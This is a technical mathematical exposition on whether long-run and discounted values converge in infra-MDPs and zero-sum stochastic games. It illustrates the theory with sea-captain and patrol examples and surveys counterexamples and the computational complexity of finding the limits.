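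We can also bound the fastest rate without computing any iterates. If some list x satisfies Ψ(x) ≤ x + μ, then applying Ψ n times gives Ψⁿ(x) ≤ x + nμ, so no state has a long-run average above μ. For the captain who wants to be at sea, take x = 0 in harbour, 10/19 at sea and −2 for a wreck, with μ = 10/19. In harbour, sailing gives Ψ(x) = 10/19, which equals x + μ. At sea, heading back in the worst wind gives 1 + 0.1 × 10/19 = 20/19, which also equals x + μ, and dropping anchor gives about 1.02, which is less. A wreck stays at −2, which is below x + μ. So no plan can guarantee more than about 53 per cent of the time at sea over long horizons. Gaubert and Gunawardena prove a formula which implies that suitable lists bring μ as close as we like to the fastest rate.

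### A state without a growth rate

The average can oscillate at states between the fastest and slowest ones. Gunawardena and Keane showed in 1995 that a topical map need not have a growth rate at every state, and Vigeral notes that this can happen with only three states. We can build such a map from two absorbing states and a starting state. The daily reward is 0 in *Zero* and 1 in *One*, and *Start* leads to one of them after a single day.

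Let B(t) be a function that begins at 0 and stays there up to t = 1. It then rises with slope 1 from 1 to 2, is flat from 2 to 4, rises with slope 1 from 4 to 8, is flat from 8 to 16, and so on, doubling the length of each stretch. For t below 0, let B(t) = 0. Now define

- Ψ(x)(Zero) = x(Zero),
- Ψ(x)(One) = x(One) + 1,
- Ψ(x)(Start) = x(Zero) + B(x(One) − x(Zero)).

The map commutes with adding a constant. It preserves order because the slope of B is always between 0 and 1, so raising x(One) cannot lower B, and raising x(Zero) by some amount lowers B by no more than that amount. After n applications to the zero list, the entry at Zero is 0, the entry at One is n, and the entry at Start is B(n − 1). The average from Start is about 0.64 (21/33) over 33 days, 0.32 over 65 days, 0.66 over 129 days and 0.33 over 257 days. This average oscillates for ever between values near 1/3 and 2/3.

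Making the agent more patient does not produce a limit either. At One, the discounted payoffs add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted value at Start is (1 − γ) · B(γ/(1 − γ)). For γ = 1 − 1/n this is B(n − 1)/n, which equals the n-stage average.

In the corresponding game, the agent names a number y at Start. The environment then either pays the agent B(y) and moves the system to Zero, or charges it y − B(y) and moves the system to One. If k days remain after this move, the two choices give totals of B(y) and B(y) − y + k, so the agent does best by naming y = k, which guarantees B(k). The trouble is that the agent can do this for every horizon only if the game allows payments and charges of unlimited size on a single day.

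No game with bounded payments can produce the map Ψ. Suppose one did, with payments no larger than M. Removing the payments would leave a map T that differs from Ψ by at most M and scales with the payoff. With 0 at Zero and Start and t at One, T would give ct at Start for some fixed c, so B(t) would stay within M of ct. Then B(t)/t would converge, but it does not. An infra-MDP with finitely many states has bounded payments, because it pays only u(s) in state s, so it cannot produce this example. If discounted values oscillate in an infra-MDP, the transitions must be the cause. *An accretive operator approach to ergodic zero-sum stochastic games* (Hochart, 2017) allows unbounded payments because a bound on payoffs is restrictive in applications.

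The sup-norm thus gives stronger results than the Euclidean norm for bounded iterates, but weaker ones for unbounded iterates. Gaubert and Vigeral (2010), in *A maximin characterisation of the escape rate of non-expansive mappings*, recall Pazy's theorem that in a Hilbert space, where distance is Euclidean, fⁿ(x)/n converges for every nonexpansive f. The bounded orbits of a rotation need not approach a cycle, but dividing by n still sends them to 0. In the sup-norm, the size of fⁿ(x)/n still converges, by a 1981 theorem of Kohlberg and Neyman that Akian, Gaubert and Marchesini (2024) extend to two-player games in *The Competitive Spectral Radius of Families of Nonexpansive Mappings*. However, the direction of fⁿ(x)/n may keep changing. In the example, the size tends to 1 because the entry at One does, while the entry at Start swings back and forth along a flat face of the cube.

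### What the limits have in common

Suppose that, for a given infra-MDP, the discounted value converges for every goal u, and let P(u) be the limit, with one entry for each starting state. The previous section showed that P(u) is a fixed point of T. Conversely, if u is a fixed point, then v = u solves v = (1 − γ)u + γT(v) for every γ, so P(u) = u. Applying P twice therefore gives the same result as applying it once, so P is a projection of all payoff functions onto the fixed points of T. P is also topical, because it inherits both defining properties from the discounted values.

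The simplest fixed-point set with some shape to it comes from a fork in the road. From F the agent moves to L or R, and both are absorbing. A payoff function v is a fixed point exactly when

v(F) = max(v(L), v(R)).

These payoff functions form two half-planes, one for each choice at the fork, that meet along a crease. The projection keeps u(L) and u(R) and replaces u(F) with the larger of the two. If the environment chose the road, the minimum would replace the maximum and the surface would bend the other way. If a fair coin toss determined the road, v(F) would be the average and the surface would be flat. In any game with finitely many moves and no chance, the fixed-point set consists of finitely many such flat pieces, and each piece corresponds to particular stationary strategies.

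The set of fixed points need not be convex. At the fork, with entries in the order L, R, F, the points (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are fixed, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 1) is not, because no road leads to a payoff of 1. However, since P never increases distances, it maps the straight line between two fixed points to a path of fixed points that is no longer than the line. For the two points at the fork, this path passes through (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

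Any two fixed points v and w also have a smallest fixed point above both. If m is the entrywise maximum of v and w, then Tm ≥ Tv = v and Tm ≥ Tw = w, so Tm ≥ m. The iterates of m rise, stay bounded and converge to a fixed point, and every fixed point above both v and w lies above this limit. For the same reason, there is a largest fixed point below both, which may be lower than their entrywise minimum. At the fork, the entrywise minimum of the two points given earlier is (0, 0, 1), but the largest fixed point below both is (0, 0, 0).

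The fixed points do not determine the limit for a particular goal, because different projections can have the same fixed-point set. One of these projections exists even when discounted values oscillate. For each state s, let w(s) be the smallest number that the guarantees Tⁿu(s) keep returning to at distant dates. Gaubert and Gunawardena use this construction to find fixed points, because Tw ≤ w and so the iterates of w decrease to a fixed point. We can read that fixed point as the agent's guarantee when the environment picks the distant date at which the goal is evaluated and reveals it only after a long delay. If we start from the largest such number instead, the agent picks the date. In the system that alternates between G and B, the fixed points are just the constants, and a goal worth 1 at G projects to 0 if the environment picks the date and to 1 if the agent does. The discounted value,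 for which the date is random, projects it to 1/2.

If discounted values do not converge, every limit point they have as γ tends to 1 is a fixed point of T, by the same argument as for a limit. Because the values vary continuously with γ, they cannot jump between isolated fixed points and must move through a continuous family of them. The constants always form such a family, so the fixed-point equation alone cannot rule out oscillation.

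## Why the limit exists with finitely many states and moves

The fixed-point equation leaves infinitely many candidates for the limit, so proving convergence requires examining how the discounted value changes with γ. With finitely many states and moves, this dependence is too simple for the value to oscillate forever.

### Chance alone

Suppose the captain knows that heading back succeeds with probability 0.7, so that no adversary is left in the problem. The captain is at sea and wants to be there. A stationary policy fixes one action in harbour and one at sea, which gives four policies. Their discounted values from the sea are:

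- dropping anchor, whatever the plan for harbour: (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.8γ)
- heading back and then staying in harbour: (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.3γ)
- heading back and sailing out again each time: 1/(1 + 0.7γ)

Dropping anchor is best when γ is below 5/7. For every γ above 5/7, it is best to head back and sail out again, so the value tends to 1/1.7, or about 0.59, as γ approaches 1.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions behaves like this. If a stationary policy moves the system by the transition matrix P, its discounted value solves the linear equations

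(I − γP)v = (1 − γ)u.

By Cramer's rule, each entry of v is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, of degree at most n when there are n states. Two such ratios agree for at most 2n values of γ unless they are identical. Because there are finitely many policies, their ranking changes at only finitely many values of γ, so one policy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. The determinant in the denominator of its value vanishes at γ = 1, but the value always lies between the smallest and largest payoffs, so the numerator must vanish there too. The common factors cancel, and the value has a limit.

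With a fixed horizon, the best move can depend on how many days are left. On the last day that a decision matters, a captain at sea does better to drop anchor, which gives a 0.8 chance of being at sea tomorrow, than to head back, which gives 0.3. Renault gives a similar example in which no strategy is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons. Discounting avoids this because the remaining problem looks the same every day.

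The γ beyond which the best policy stays fixed depends on the goal. An agent will accept a loss today for a slightly better future only if it is patient enough, and the smaller the improvement, the more patience it needs, so there may be no single γ that works for all goals. Like the known-date averages, the values still converge uniformly over all goals with payoffs between 0 and 1, because both are 1-Lipschitz in u.

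### Any credal sets, finitely many actions

In an infra-MDP, the agent has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy for each γ, and with finitely many actions there are only finitely many such policies. Let v^π be the discounted value that policy π guarantees against the adversary. The optimal discounted value is the maximum of these finitely many functions, so it converges if each v^π does.

Once π is fixed, only the adversary has choices left. It may have infinitely many, since a credal set can have a curved boundary, so we can't count policies as Blackwell did. Renault reports a theorem he and Xavier Venel published in 2017. It proves convergence for one-player problems with a compact state space, continuous payoffs and transitions that satisfy a nonexpansiveness condition. A finite state set always meets that condition, and there is also a short direct proof for that case.

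Let v and w be two limit points of the optimal value in the adversary's problem as γ tends to 1, along different sequences of γ, and fix a starting state s. For each γ, the adversary has an optimal stationary plan, which picks one distribution from the credal set at each state. Because credal sets are closed and bounded, we can take a subsequence of the sequence leading to v along which the plans converge to some plan p and their occupancy measures converge to some distribution d. By the flow-conservation rule, d is unchanged by a day's play under p. The discounted payoffs also converge, so v(s) equals the expected value of u under d.

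Now compare w with these quantities.

- If the starting state is drawn from d, the adversary can follow p and hold the expected payoff to that of u under d on every day, for every γ. The expected value of w under d is therefore at most the expected value of u under d.
- Since w is a fixed point of the one-step map, no choice by the adversary can make the expected value of w fall from one day to the next. Its average over any occupancy measure from s is therefore at least w(s), and so is its expected value under d.

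Together these give

w(s) ≤ (expected value of w under d) ≤ (expected value of u under d) = v(s).

Exchanging v and w gives v(s) ≤ w(s), so v and w are equal and the adversary's problem has a limit. Kosoy's Claim 2 therefore also holds for the discounted value in any infra-MDP with finitely many states and actions, whatever its credal sets.

The limit can exist even though no plan of the adversary stays optimal as γ approaches 1. Take a state *Start* with payoff 1 and the absorbing states *Zero* and *One*, with payoffs 0 and 1. From *Start* the adversary chooses p between 0 and ½, and the system moves to *Zero* with probability p, moves to *One* with probability p², and otherwise stays put. (The credal set also contains the mixtures of these distributions, but they only raise the chance of *One* for a given chance of *Zero*.) Let λ = 1 − γ. A smaller p reduces the agent's payoff from ending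 in *One*, which is about p, but increases its payoff from the time spent in *Start*, which is about λ/p. The adversary minimises the total by choosing p ≈ √λ, which leaves the agent with about 2√λ. The limit value is therefore 0, although the plans converge to p = 0, under which the system never leaves *Start* and the agent receives 1 for ever. The proof still works because it uses the limiting plan only from d, and here d puts all its weight on *Zero*.

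When credal sets are curved, the boundaries of two of them can also cross infinitely often near the point that matters in the limit. The better of two actions, and therefore the agent's ranking of policies, then keeps changing as γ tends to 1. Both actions have the same limit value in this case, so an agent that always chooses either one loses an amount that tends to 0.

### Moves made at the same time

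In games where both sides move at once, the agent must be able to choose its moves at random, with any probabilities. It then has infinitely many policies, so we can no longer take a maximum over finitely many.

Suppose a captain wants to slip out of a blockaded harbour, and the patrol boat has fuel for one sortie. Each night the captain and the patrol each decide whether to sail, without knowing what the other has decided.

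| | Patrol waits | Patrol goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Captain waits | another night | captain escapes |
| Captain sails | captain escapes | captain is caught |

If the patrol goes out while the captain waits, its fuel is gone and the captain can leave safely. An escape pays 1 a day from that day on, and everything else pays 0. Renault lists the value of this game, without the story, as 1/(1 + √λ), and we can derive it from a single equation. Let q be the probability that the captain sails tonight, and v the discounted value. If the patrol goes out, the captain escapes with probability 1 − q. If it waits, the captain gets 1 by sailing and γv by waiting. The best q makes the patrol's two options equally good, so

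1 − q = q + (1 − q)γv = v.

Substituting q = 1 − v gives

(1 − λ)v² − 2v + 1 = 0,

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is v = 1/(1 + √λ). (If payoffs depend on the state alone, as in an ambidistribution, the first payoff arrives a day later and the value is 1 − √λ.)

The captain sails with probability √λ/(1 + √λ), which is about 9 per cent a night at λ = 0.01 and 1 per cent at λ = 0.0001. As γ tends to 1, the value tends to 1 and the probability of sailing tends to 0. But a captain who never sails gets nothing if the patrol never goes out. Blackwell's conclusion that one stationary policy is optimal for all γ near 1 is therefore false for simultaneous moves, even when each side has only two moves.

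Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the value still converges in every game with finitely many states and moves. Renault sets out their proof, which starts by treating λ, the values and both sides' move probabilities as unknowns. The probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one in each state. The agent's probabilities must secure at least the claimed value against each of the opponent's moves, and the opponent's probabilities must hold the agent to at most that value for each of the agent's moves. Because there are finitely many states and moves, these conditions form a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

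The next step removes the probabilities, using a theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg: if finitely many polynomial conditions define a set of points, then finitely many polynomial conditions also define its projection onto fewer coordinates. So finitely many polynomial conditions relate λ directly to the values. For the captain and the patrol, the quadratic above is such a condition, and it does not contain q.

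A function of λ that such conditions define is, for small enough λ, a power series in some fractional power λ^(1/M), where M is a whole number. The series might have contained negative powers, but the value is bounded, so it has the form

v = r₀ + r₁λ^(1/M) + r₂λ^(2/M) + …,

and tends to r₀. In the captain's game M is 2 and the series begins 1 − √λ + λ − λ√λ. A function of this kind changes direction only finitely often near 0, so it cannot oscillate as B(t) did in the last section. Its total movement as λ falls to 0 is finite.

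That finite movement also gives every state a growth rate. Let eₙ be the largest difference, over starting states, between the n-stage average value and the discounted value at λ = 1/n. Because the Shapley operator is nonexpansive,

(n + 1)eₙ₊₁ ≤ neₙ + n · (movement of the discounted value from λ = 1/n to λ = 1/(n + 1)).

The movements have a finite sum, so eₙ tends to 0 and the n-stage averages converge to the same limit as the discounted values. Renault believes this argument is due to Abraham Neyman. The averages need not have a fractional power series of their own, because Bewley and Kohlberg found a game in which they shrink like (ln n)/n.

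### How fast the value approaches its limit

When every credal set is a polytope (a convex set with finitely many corners), the discounted value is a ratio of polynomials in λ once λ is small enough, and its distance from the limit is at most a constant times λ. The value can converge much more slowly when moves are simultaneous or credal sets are curved. The table gives the distance from the limit in three of the examples.

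| Example | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses G or B | 0.026 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Captain and patrol | 0.24 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| *Start* with the curved credal set | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.020 |

If we read λ as the daily chance that the game stops, the game's expected length is 1/λ days. The agent choosing between G and B comes within 0.01 of the limit when the expected length is about 26 days, but the captain facing the patrol needs an expected length of about 9,800 days. A limit value may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent can guarantee over any practical horizon, even when each side has two moves.

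### A formula for the limit

The Bewley–Kohlberg proof shows that a limit exists but does not give a convenient expression for it. In 2019, Luc Attia and Miquel Oliu-Barton published one that uses the determinants in Cramer's rule.

Fix a starting state in a game with n states. Let i be a stationary plan for the agent that names one definite move in each state, and j such a plan for the opponent. Let D₀(i, j) be the determinant of I − γP, where P is the transition matrix under these plans. Let D(i, j) be the same determinant with the starting state's column replaced by the daily payoffs times λ. The discounted payoff under i and j is then D(i, j)/D₀(i, j). For any number z, form the table with entries

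W(i, j) = D(i, j) − zD₀(i, j).

An entry is positive exactly when the two plans give the agent more than z. The table defines a one-shot zero-sum game in which the agent picks a row and the opponent picks a column. The discounted value of the original game is the only z for which this one-shot game has value 0.

This holds because a determinant is linear in each row, and the moves in a state affect only one row of each matrix. So if a player randomises independently in each state, the resulting determinant is the average of the determinants for the definite plans. When z equals the discounted value, the agent's optimal probabilities guarantee it at least 0 in the table, and the opponent's optimal probabilities hold it to at most 0. No other z gives the table a value of 0, because D₀ is at least λⁿ, so raising z by δ lowers the table's value by at least δλⁿ.

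Dividing the value of the table by λⁿ and letting λ tend to 0 gives a limit F(z), which may be infinite. The limit value is the unique number w such that F(z) is positive for every z below w and negative for every z above it.

The captain's game has three states: still in harbour, escaped and caught. For z between 0 and 1, the value of the table is

λ² · [(1 − z)² − λz²] / (2 − z + λz).

This is 0 at z = 1/(1 + √λ), as it should be. Dividing by λ³ and letting λ tend to 0 gives +∞ for z below 1, −1 at z = 1, and −∞ for z above 1, so the limit value is 1. The formula replaces a game over time with one-shot games, but these can be large. With ten states and two moves per player in each, the table has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

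### Does long-run power have finitely many flat pieces?

Kosoy calls an ambidistribution *polytopic* if we can build it from the expected values under finitely many probability distributions by taking maxima and minima. Kosoy conjectures that, with finitely many states, these are exactly the ambidistributions whose graphs consist of finitely many flat pieces. The conjecture is true because the three defining conditions imply that, on each flat piece, the ambidistribution is an expected value under some distribution, and Sergei Ovchinnikov proved in 2002 that a continuous function with finitely many linear pieces is always a maximum of minima of those pieces.

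A further conjecture is that φ(γ) and its limit are polytopic. For the discounted value, this is true if all the credal sets are polytopes. Once the agent has fixed a policy, the adversary can do as well using only corners of these polytopes, because a linear function on a polytope attains its minimum at a corner. Each policy and choice of corners determines an occupancy measure, which gives an expected value of u. The discounted value is the minimum of this expected value over the adversary's finitely many choices of corners, maximized over the agent's finitely many policies. Each occupancy measure converges as γ tends to 1, because its entries are ratios of polynomials in γ and these ratios stay between 0 and 1. The limit is therefore also a finite maximum of minima.

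We can write it out in full for the captain whose chance of getting back lies between 0.5 and 0.9. From the sea, the captain's long-run power is the largest of

- u(harbour),
- u(wreck),
- the smaller of ⅔u(sea) + ⅓u(harbour) and (10/19)u(sea) + (9/19)u(harbour).

The captain can end up in harbour for good, wrecked for good, or going back and forth forever. In the last case, the wind determines how the time is divided. The numbers for these three cases give the long-run guarantee for every goal the captain could have.

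A curved credal set breaks the conjecture. Suppose that the next state is one of three absorbing states, and that the credal set is a disc of radius 0.3 around the distribution that gives each a probability of ⅓. If m is the average of the three payoffs, the limit value is

m − 0.3 · √[(u₁ − m)² + (u₂ − m)² + (u₃ − m)²].

The graph of this function is curved like a cone, and no finite number of flat pieces can reproduce it.

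For φ(γ) as Kosoy defines it, the known-date average, the conjecture fails even without an adversary. Let the agent wait in a state H for as long as it likes. When it leaves, the system moves to A or B with equal probability. Each day after that it stays in A with probability ½ or in B with probability ¼, and otherwise moves to an absorbing state C. Set u(C) = 0, u(B) = −1, u(H) = −1 and u(A) = a, with a positive. An agent that knows the date wants to arrive when the system is still fairly likely to be in A but has probably left B. If m full days pass between reaching A or B and the date that counts, the expected payoff is

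½ · (a/2ᵐ − 1/4ᵐ).

The best m is 0 for a above 1.5, 1 for a between 0.75 and 1.5, 2 for a between 0.375 and 0.75, and so on. Each change of m puts a kink in the guarantee for every date distant enough to allow both options. In this example the guarantees are convex functions of u, so averaging them over dates cannot remove a kink, and both φ(γ) and its limit have infinitely many pieces. The discounted value does not have this problem, and its limit from H is the larger of u(H) and u(C).

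### How hard the limit is to compute

The direct method is to choose γ close to 1 and find the discounted value by repeated substitution, but the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/λ. If the system leaves a state with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ a day, the discounted value barely depends on what happens afterwards unless λ is well below 2⁻⁵⁰, and the method then needs more than 10¹⁵ rounds.

With chance alone, *linear programming* avoids this. A linear program asks for the best value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The long-run limit in an MDP is the smallest list g for which some list h satisfies

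g ≥ Pₐg and g + h ≥ u + Pₐh

for every action a, where Pₐg is the expected value of g tomorrow after that action. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes what was known about solving such programs. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, the running time has had a polynomial bound, but the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, which removes that dependence. For an MDP, the number of operations needed to find the exact limit is now polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have.

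An adversary makes the problem harder, because maxima and minima together no longer fit into a linear program of this simple form. If the credal sets are given by lists of corners, an infra-MDP is a stochastic game with *perfect information*, in which the agent moves, the adversary sees the move and picks a corner, and chance determines the next state. Computer scientists have studied two special cases for decades. In a mean-payoff game, there is no chance, and the players move a token along arrows that carry payments. In Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, some moves are coin tosses and the agent tries to reach a target. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showed in 2009 that solving simple stochastic games is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving perfect-information stochastic games with discounted or long-run average payoffs.

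A proposed answer to such a game is easy to check. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, and we can use linear programming to compute what the policy guarantees. The adversary's policy can be checked in the same way. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and for a long time no one knew a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal one.

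A natural method to try is *strategy improvement*, which starts from any policy, changes actions that could do better, and repeats. It resembles the simplex method for linear programs, which moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron. *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) describes how researchers turned slow examples for strategy improvement into slow examples for the simplex method, showing that several well-known rules for choosing the next corner, including random ones, are not polynomial. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) gives a polynomial-time reduction from simple stochastic games to deciding whether a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program, has a solution.

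In October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed algorithms that solve mean-payoff and stochastic games in *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. In November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. For an infra-MDP whose corners are listed, a computer can therefore find the long-run guarantee for any given goal in polynomial time.

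Kalai lists this result separately from the new algorithm for linear programming, which does not obviously imply it. An older reduction turns mean-payoff games into linear programs, but the coefficients are too long to write out in polynomial time. A strongly polynomial algorithm needs few arithmetic operations to solve such a program, but each operation still has to handle the long numbers.

Finding the guarantee for one goal is also much easier than writing down the whole measure of power. Suppose chance sends the system to one of k forks with equal probability, and at each fork the agent chooses between two absorbing states. The guarantee for any one goal is the average of k maxima, which is quick to compute. But the ambidistribution has 2ᵏ flat pieces, one for each combination of choices, so with 50 forks a full list would have more than 10¹⁵ entries.

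The perfect-information algorithm does not cover simultaneous moves, where the limit can be irrational even if every probability and payoff is rational. For example, if the captain's game also includes a storm that sinks the captain's boat with probability ½ whenever both sides wait, the limit value v satisfies v² − 4v + 2 = 0, which gives v = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. In a perfect-information game with rational probabilities and payoffs, the limit is always rational, because it is an expected payoff under one of finitely many limiting occupancy measures.

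## How infinitely many moves can destroy the limit

Every proof in the last section that the discounted value converges requires the agent to have finitely many moves. With infinitely many, the value can oscillate for ever, even in a system with four states where the two sides never move at the same time. Renault works through such a game, a variant of one that Bruno Ziliotto published in 2016.

### The crossing game

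Of the four states, *Zero* and *One* are absorbing. The payoff is 0 in *Zero* and *Low*, and 1 in *One* and *High*.

- In *Low* the agent picks a number α. The system moves to *High* with probability α, falls into *Zero* with probability α², and otherwise stays.
- In *High* the adversary picks a number β. The system moves to *Low* with probability β, settles in *One* with probability β², and otherwise stays.

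The adversary may pick any β from 0 to ½. The agent must pick α from 0 and the positive integer powers of ¼ (¼, 1/16, 1/64 and so on). Renault leaves out 0, which never helps the agent, but including it means the set of choices contains its limit point. This is an infra-MDP. Each α leads to a single distribution, and in *High* the agent has one action, whose credal set contains the distributions for every β and their mixtures.

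Let λ = 1 − γ be the daily chance that the game stops, and suppose the agent receives the payoff of the final state. A visit to *Low* ends badly if the game stops there or the system falls into *Zero*. A small α makes the visit long, about 1/α days, so the game may well stop before the system crosses. A large α makes the crossing dangerous, because a fall into *Zero* is α times as likely as a crossing. To leading order, the chance that a visit ends badly is

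λ/α + α.

This is smallest at α = √λ, where it equals 2√λ. If the agent has to use α = a√λ instead, the chance is (a + 1/a)√λ. The adversary has the same problem in *High*, and since it can always pick β = √λ, each visit to *High* ends in the agent's favour with a probability of about 2√λ. The system goes back and forth until one of these endings occurs, so the agent's value is approximately

v = 2 / (2 + a + 1/a) = 2a / (1 + a)².

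If every α from 0 to ½ were available, the agent would take a = 1 and the value would tend to ½. Because the available values have gaps, the result depends on where √λ falls among them.

- If λ = 16⁻ⁿ, then √λ = 4⁻ⁿ is on the menu, and the value tends to ½.
- If λ = 16⁻ⁿ/4, the nearest options are 2√λ and √λ/2. Both give a + 1/a = 2.5, and the value tends to 2/4.5 = 4/9.

(At the end of the proof, Renault names two other sequences, but they do not meet the conditions of the tutorial's own lemmas.) The equation v = λu + (1 − λ)T(v) gives the exact values:

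| Expected length 1/λ, in days | Best α | Value from *Low* | Value from *High* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1/16 | 0.471 | 0.529 |
| 1,024 | 1/16 | 0.430 | 0.463 |
| 4,096 | 1/64 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| 16,384 | 1/64 | 0.441 | 0.449 |
| 65,536 | 1/256 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| 262,144 | 1/256 | 0.443 | 0.446 |

The value completes one cycle each time the expected length grows sixteenfold. The swings get larger as the menu gets sparser. If the menu contained only 0 and the powers of 1/10,000, the value would swing between 0.5 and about 0.02.

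Payoffs in this game depend only on the state, so for each λ the discounted values for all possible goals form an ambidistribution. These ambidistributions have no limit, because the values for this one goal do not converge. The fixed-point equation does not rule out this oscillation, since any payoff function that is 0 at *Zero*, 1 at *One* and the same number at *Low* and *High* is a fixed point of T. These functions form a line, and the discounted values oscillate along it.

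The known-date average still converges, by the periodic-orbit theorem. As the date grows more distant, the guarantee starting from *Low* rises and the guarantee starting from *High* falls, and both tend to about 0.4. The average over n days, however, does not converge. Renault reports a theorem by Ziliotto that, in games with compact state and action sets and continuous payoffs and transitions, the n-day values converge uniformly if and only if the discounted values do. *Low* therefore has no growth rate, even though every daily payoff is between 0 and 1.

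### Oscillation and return

In 2015 Sylvain Sorin and Guillaume Vigeral turned this mechanism into a general recipe, which Vigeral later summarised. They join two halves, one where the agent receives 0 a day and one where it receives 1. Let Q₀ be the chance that a visit to the first half lasts until the game stops, counting a fall into an absorbing state there, and let Q₁ be the same chance for the second half. If both tend to 0, the value approaches

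Q₁ / (Q₀ + Q₁).

In the crossing game Q₁ is about 2√λ, while Q₀ swings between 2√λ and 2.5√λ. If the system could cross only once, from *Low* to *High*, and then stayed there, these swings would not matter, because the chance of failure would still tend to 0 and the value to 1. But at λ = 1/65,536 the system makes about 128 visits, each lasting around 256 days, so a small disadvantage on every visit adds up.

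According to Vigeral, all the examples known in 2017 seem to combine oscillating transition probabilities with the possibility of returning to a state after leaving it. This oscillation doesn't occur in games with finitely many states and moves. In games with only one non-absorbing state, play can't return to that state after leaving it, and the values converge even with infinitely many moves, provided that the sets of moves are compact and the payoffs and transitions are continuous.

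### Vigeral's game of 2013

*A zero-sum stochastic game with compact action sets and no asymptotic value* (Vigeral, 2013) gives an example with four states and actions taken from an interval in which the values have no limit as patience grows. This refuted the conjecture that a limit exists whenever the number of states is finite, the action sets are compact, and payoffs and transitions are continuous. Game theorists had good reason to expect a limit. We can compress a whole game into the time from 0 to 1, so that each day is a short step. As patience grows the steps shrink, so the values ought to approach the value of some game in continuous time.

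Any counterexample needs at least four states. Suppose that only one state s had an oscillating value, with limit points v′ < v. If the adversary plays optimally for the lower limit, leaving s is worth at most v′, so an agent that still obtains v must receive at least v a day while it stays. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, it must receive at most v′ a day while it stays. But the agent receives u(s) each day in s whatever the two sides do, and u(s) cannot be both at least v and at most v′. So at least two states must oscillate. There must also be two states with convergent values, because the best and worst starting states both have convergent values, and if they were the same state, every state would have the same limit.

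Vigeral made the two convergent states absorbing, with payoffs −1 and 1, and gave the other two states the same pair of payoffs, so the oscillation had to come from the transitions. A small change in the payoffs changes the discounted values only slightly for every λ at once, but the effect of a small change in the transitions can build up over a long game.

The starting point was a finite game that Bewley and Kohlberg had studied. In each of the two non-absorbing states, both players choose *stay* or *quit*. If exactly one quits, the system moves to the other non-absorbing state. If both quit, it is absorbed at the current payoff with some probability, which we can call p₊ in the state that pays 1 and p₋ in the state that pays −1. The limit value is

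(√p₊ − √p₋) / (√p₊ + √p₋),

so only the ratio of p₊ to p₋ matters. In a finite game this ratio is fixed. Vigeral let the probabilities depend on actions from an interval, so that the ratio could keep oscillating as the actions approached 0.

To find suitable transitions, Vigeral worked backwards and chose the values before the game. They are s(λ) + √λ in one state and s(λ) − √λ in the other, with

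s(λ) = sin(ln λ)/16.

Both players choose actions between 0 and 1/16. Vigeral required that, for discount rate λ, a player who picks the action λ receives exactly the prescribed value whatever the opponent does. For each pair of different actions, this gives four equations for the four unknown transition probabilities. The solutions are continuous and lie between 0 and ½, so they define a game. If the players pick small actions i and j, the system crosses with probability of order √i + √j and is absorbed with probability of order √(ij). Both probabilities include factors that oscillate infinitely often near 0. The value swings between about −1/16 and 1/16, completing one cycle each time patience increases 535-fold.

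These transition functions have no derivative at 0, but Vigeral argues that this does not cause the oscillations. Relabelling the actions makes the functions as smooth as we like without changing any value, so the oscillations remain.

For games of n days, Vigeral replaced sin(ln λ) with the slower function sin(ln(−ln λ)). The discounted values then change so gradually that the n-day averages follow them and also fail to converge. Over one full oscillation, the horizon grows from n days to about n⁵³⁵ days.

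Vigeral also remarks, without giving the construction, that much faster and larger swings are possible. In one such game, the agent can guarantee an average of 1 whenever the number of days is 10²ᵏ (such as 100 or 10,000), while the opponent can hold it to −1 whenever the number is 10²ᵏ⁺¹ (such as 1,000). Some daily payoffs in this game must lie outside the range from −1 to 1, because an agent that has averaged 1 over the first 100 days can average −1 over 1,000 days only if it loses an average of 11/9 a day over the remaining 900.

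### Ruling out the oscillations

*Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral, 2013) identifies a large class of games without this problem. It uses *o-minimal structures*, which are families of sets that include every set defined by polynomial equations and are closed under unions, complements and projections. On the number line, such a family contains only finite unions of intervals and single points. A function is *definable* if its graph belongs to the family.

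The last condition excludes infinite oscillation. The sine function on the whole line has infinitely many isolated zeros, so it is not definable, but its restriction to a bounded interval can be. One o-minimal structure contains polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and all functions that are analytic on a closed box. The agent's menu in the crossing game consists of infinitely many isolated points, so it does not belong to any o-minimal structure.

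In an infra-MDP with finitely many states, the discounted value has a limit as λ goes to 0 if, for each state s, the pairs of an action a and a distribution in K(s, a) form a definable set. Maxima and minima over definable sets are definable, so T is definable. The equation v = λu + (1 − λ)T(v) then makes the discounted value a definable function of λ. A definable function of one variable changes direction only finitely often, and the value is bounded, so it converges. The argument works for any goal, because u is just a list of numbers. It extends Bewley and Kohlberg's proof from polynomial conditions to a much wider class.

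Payoffs matter just as little when they depend on actions. Bolte and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities are polynomials in the two sides' actions, the limit exists for any continuous payoff function, even with simultaneous moves. Polynomials can approximate the payoffs as closely as we like, and a small error in the payoffs changes every long-run average by at most that error.

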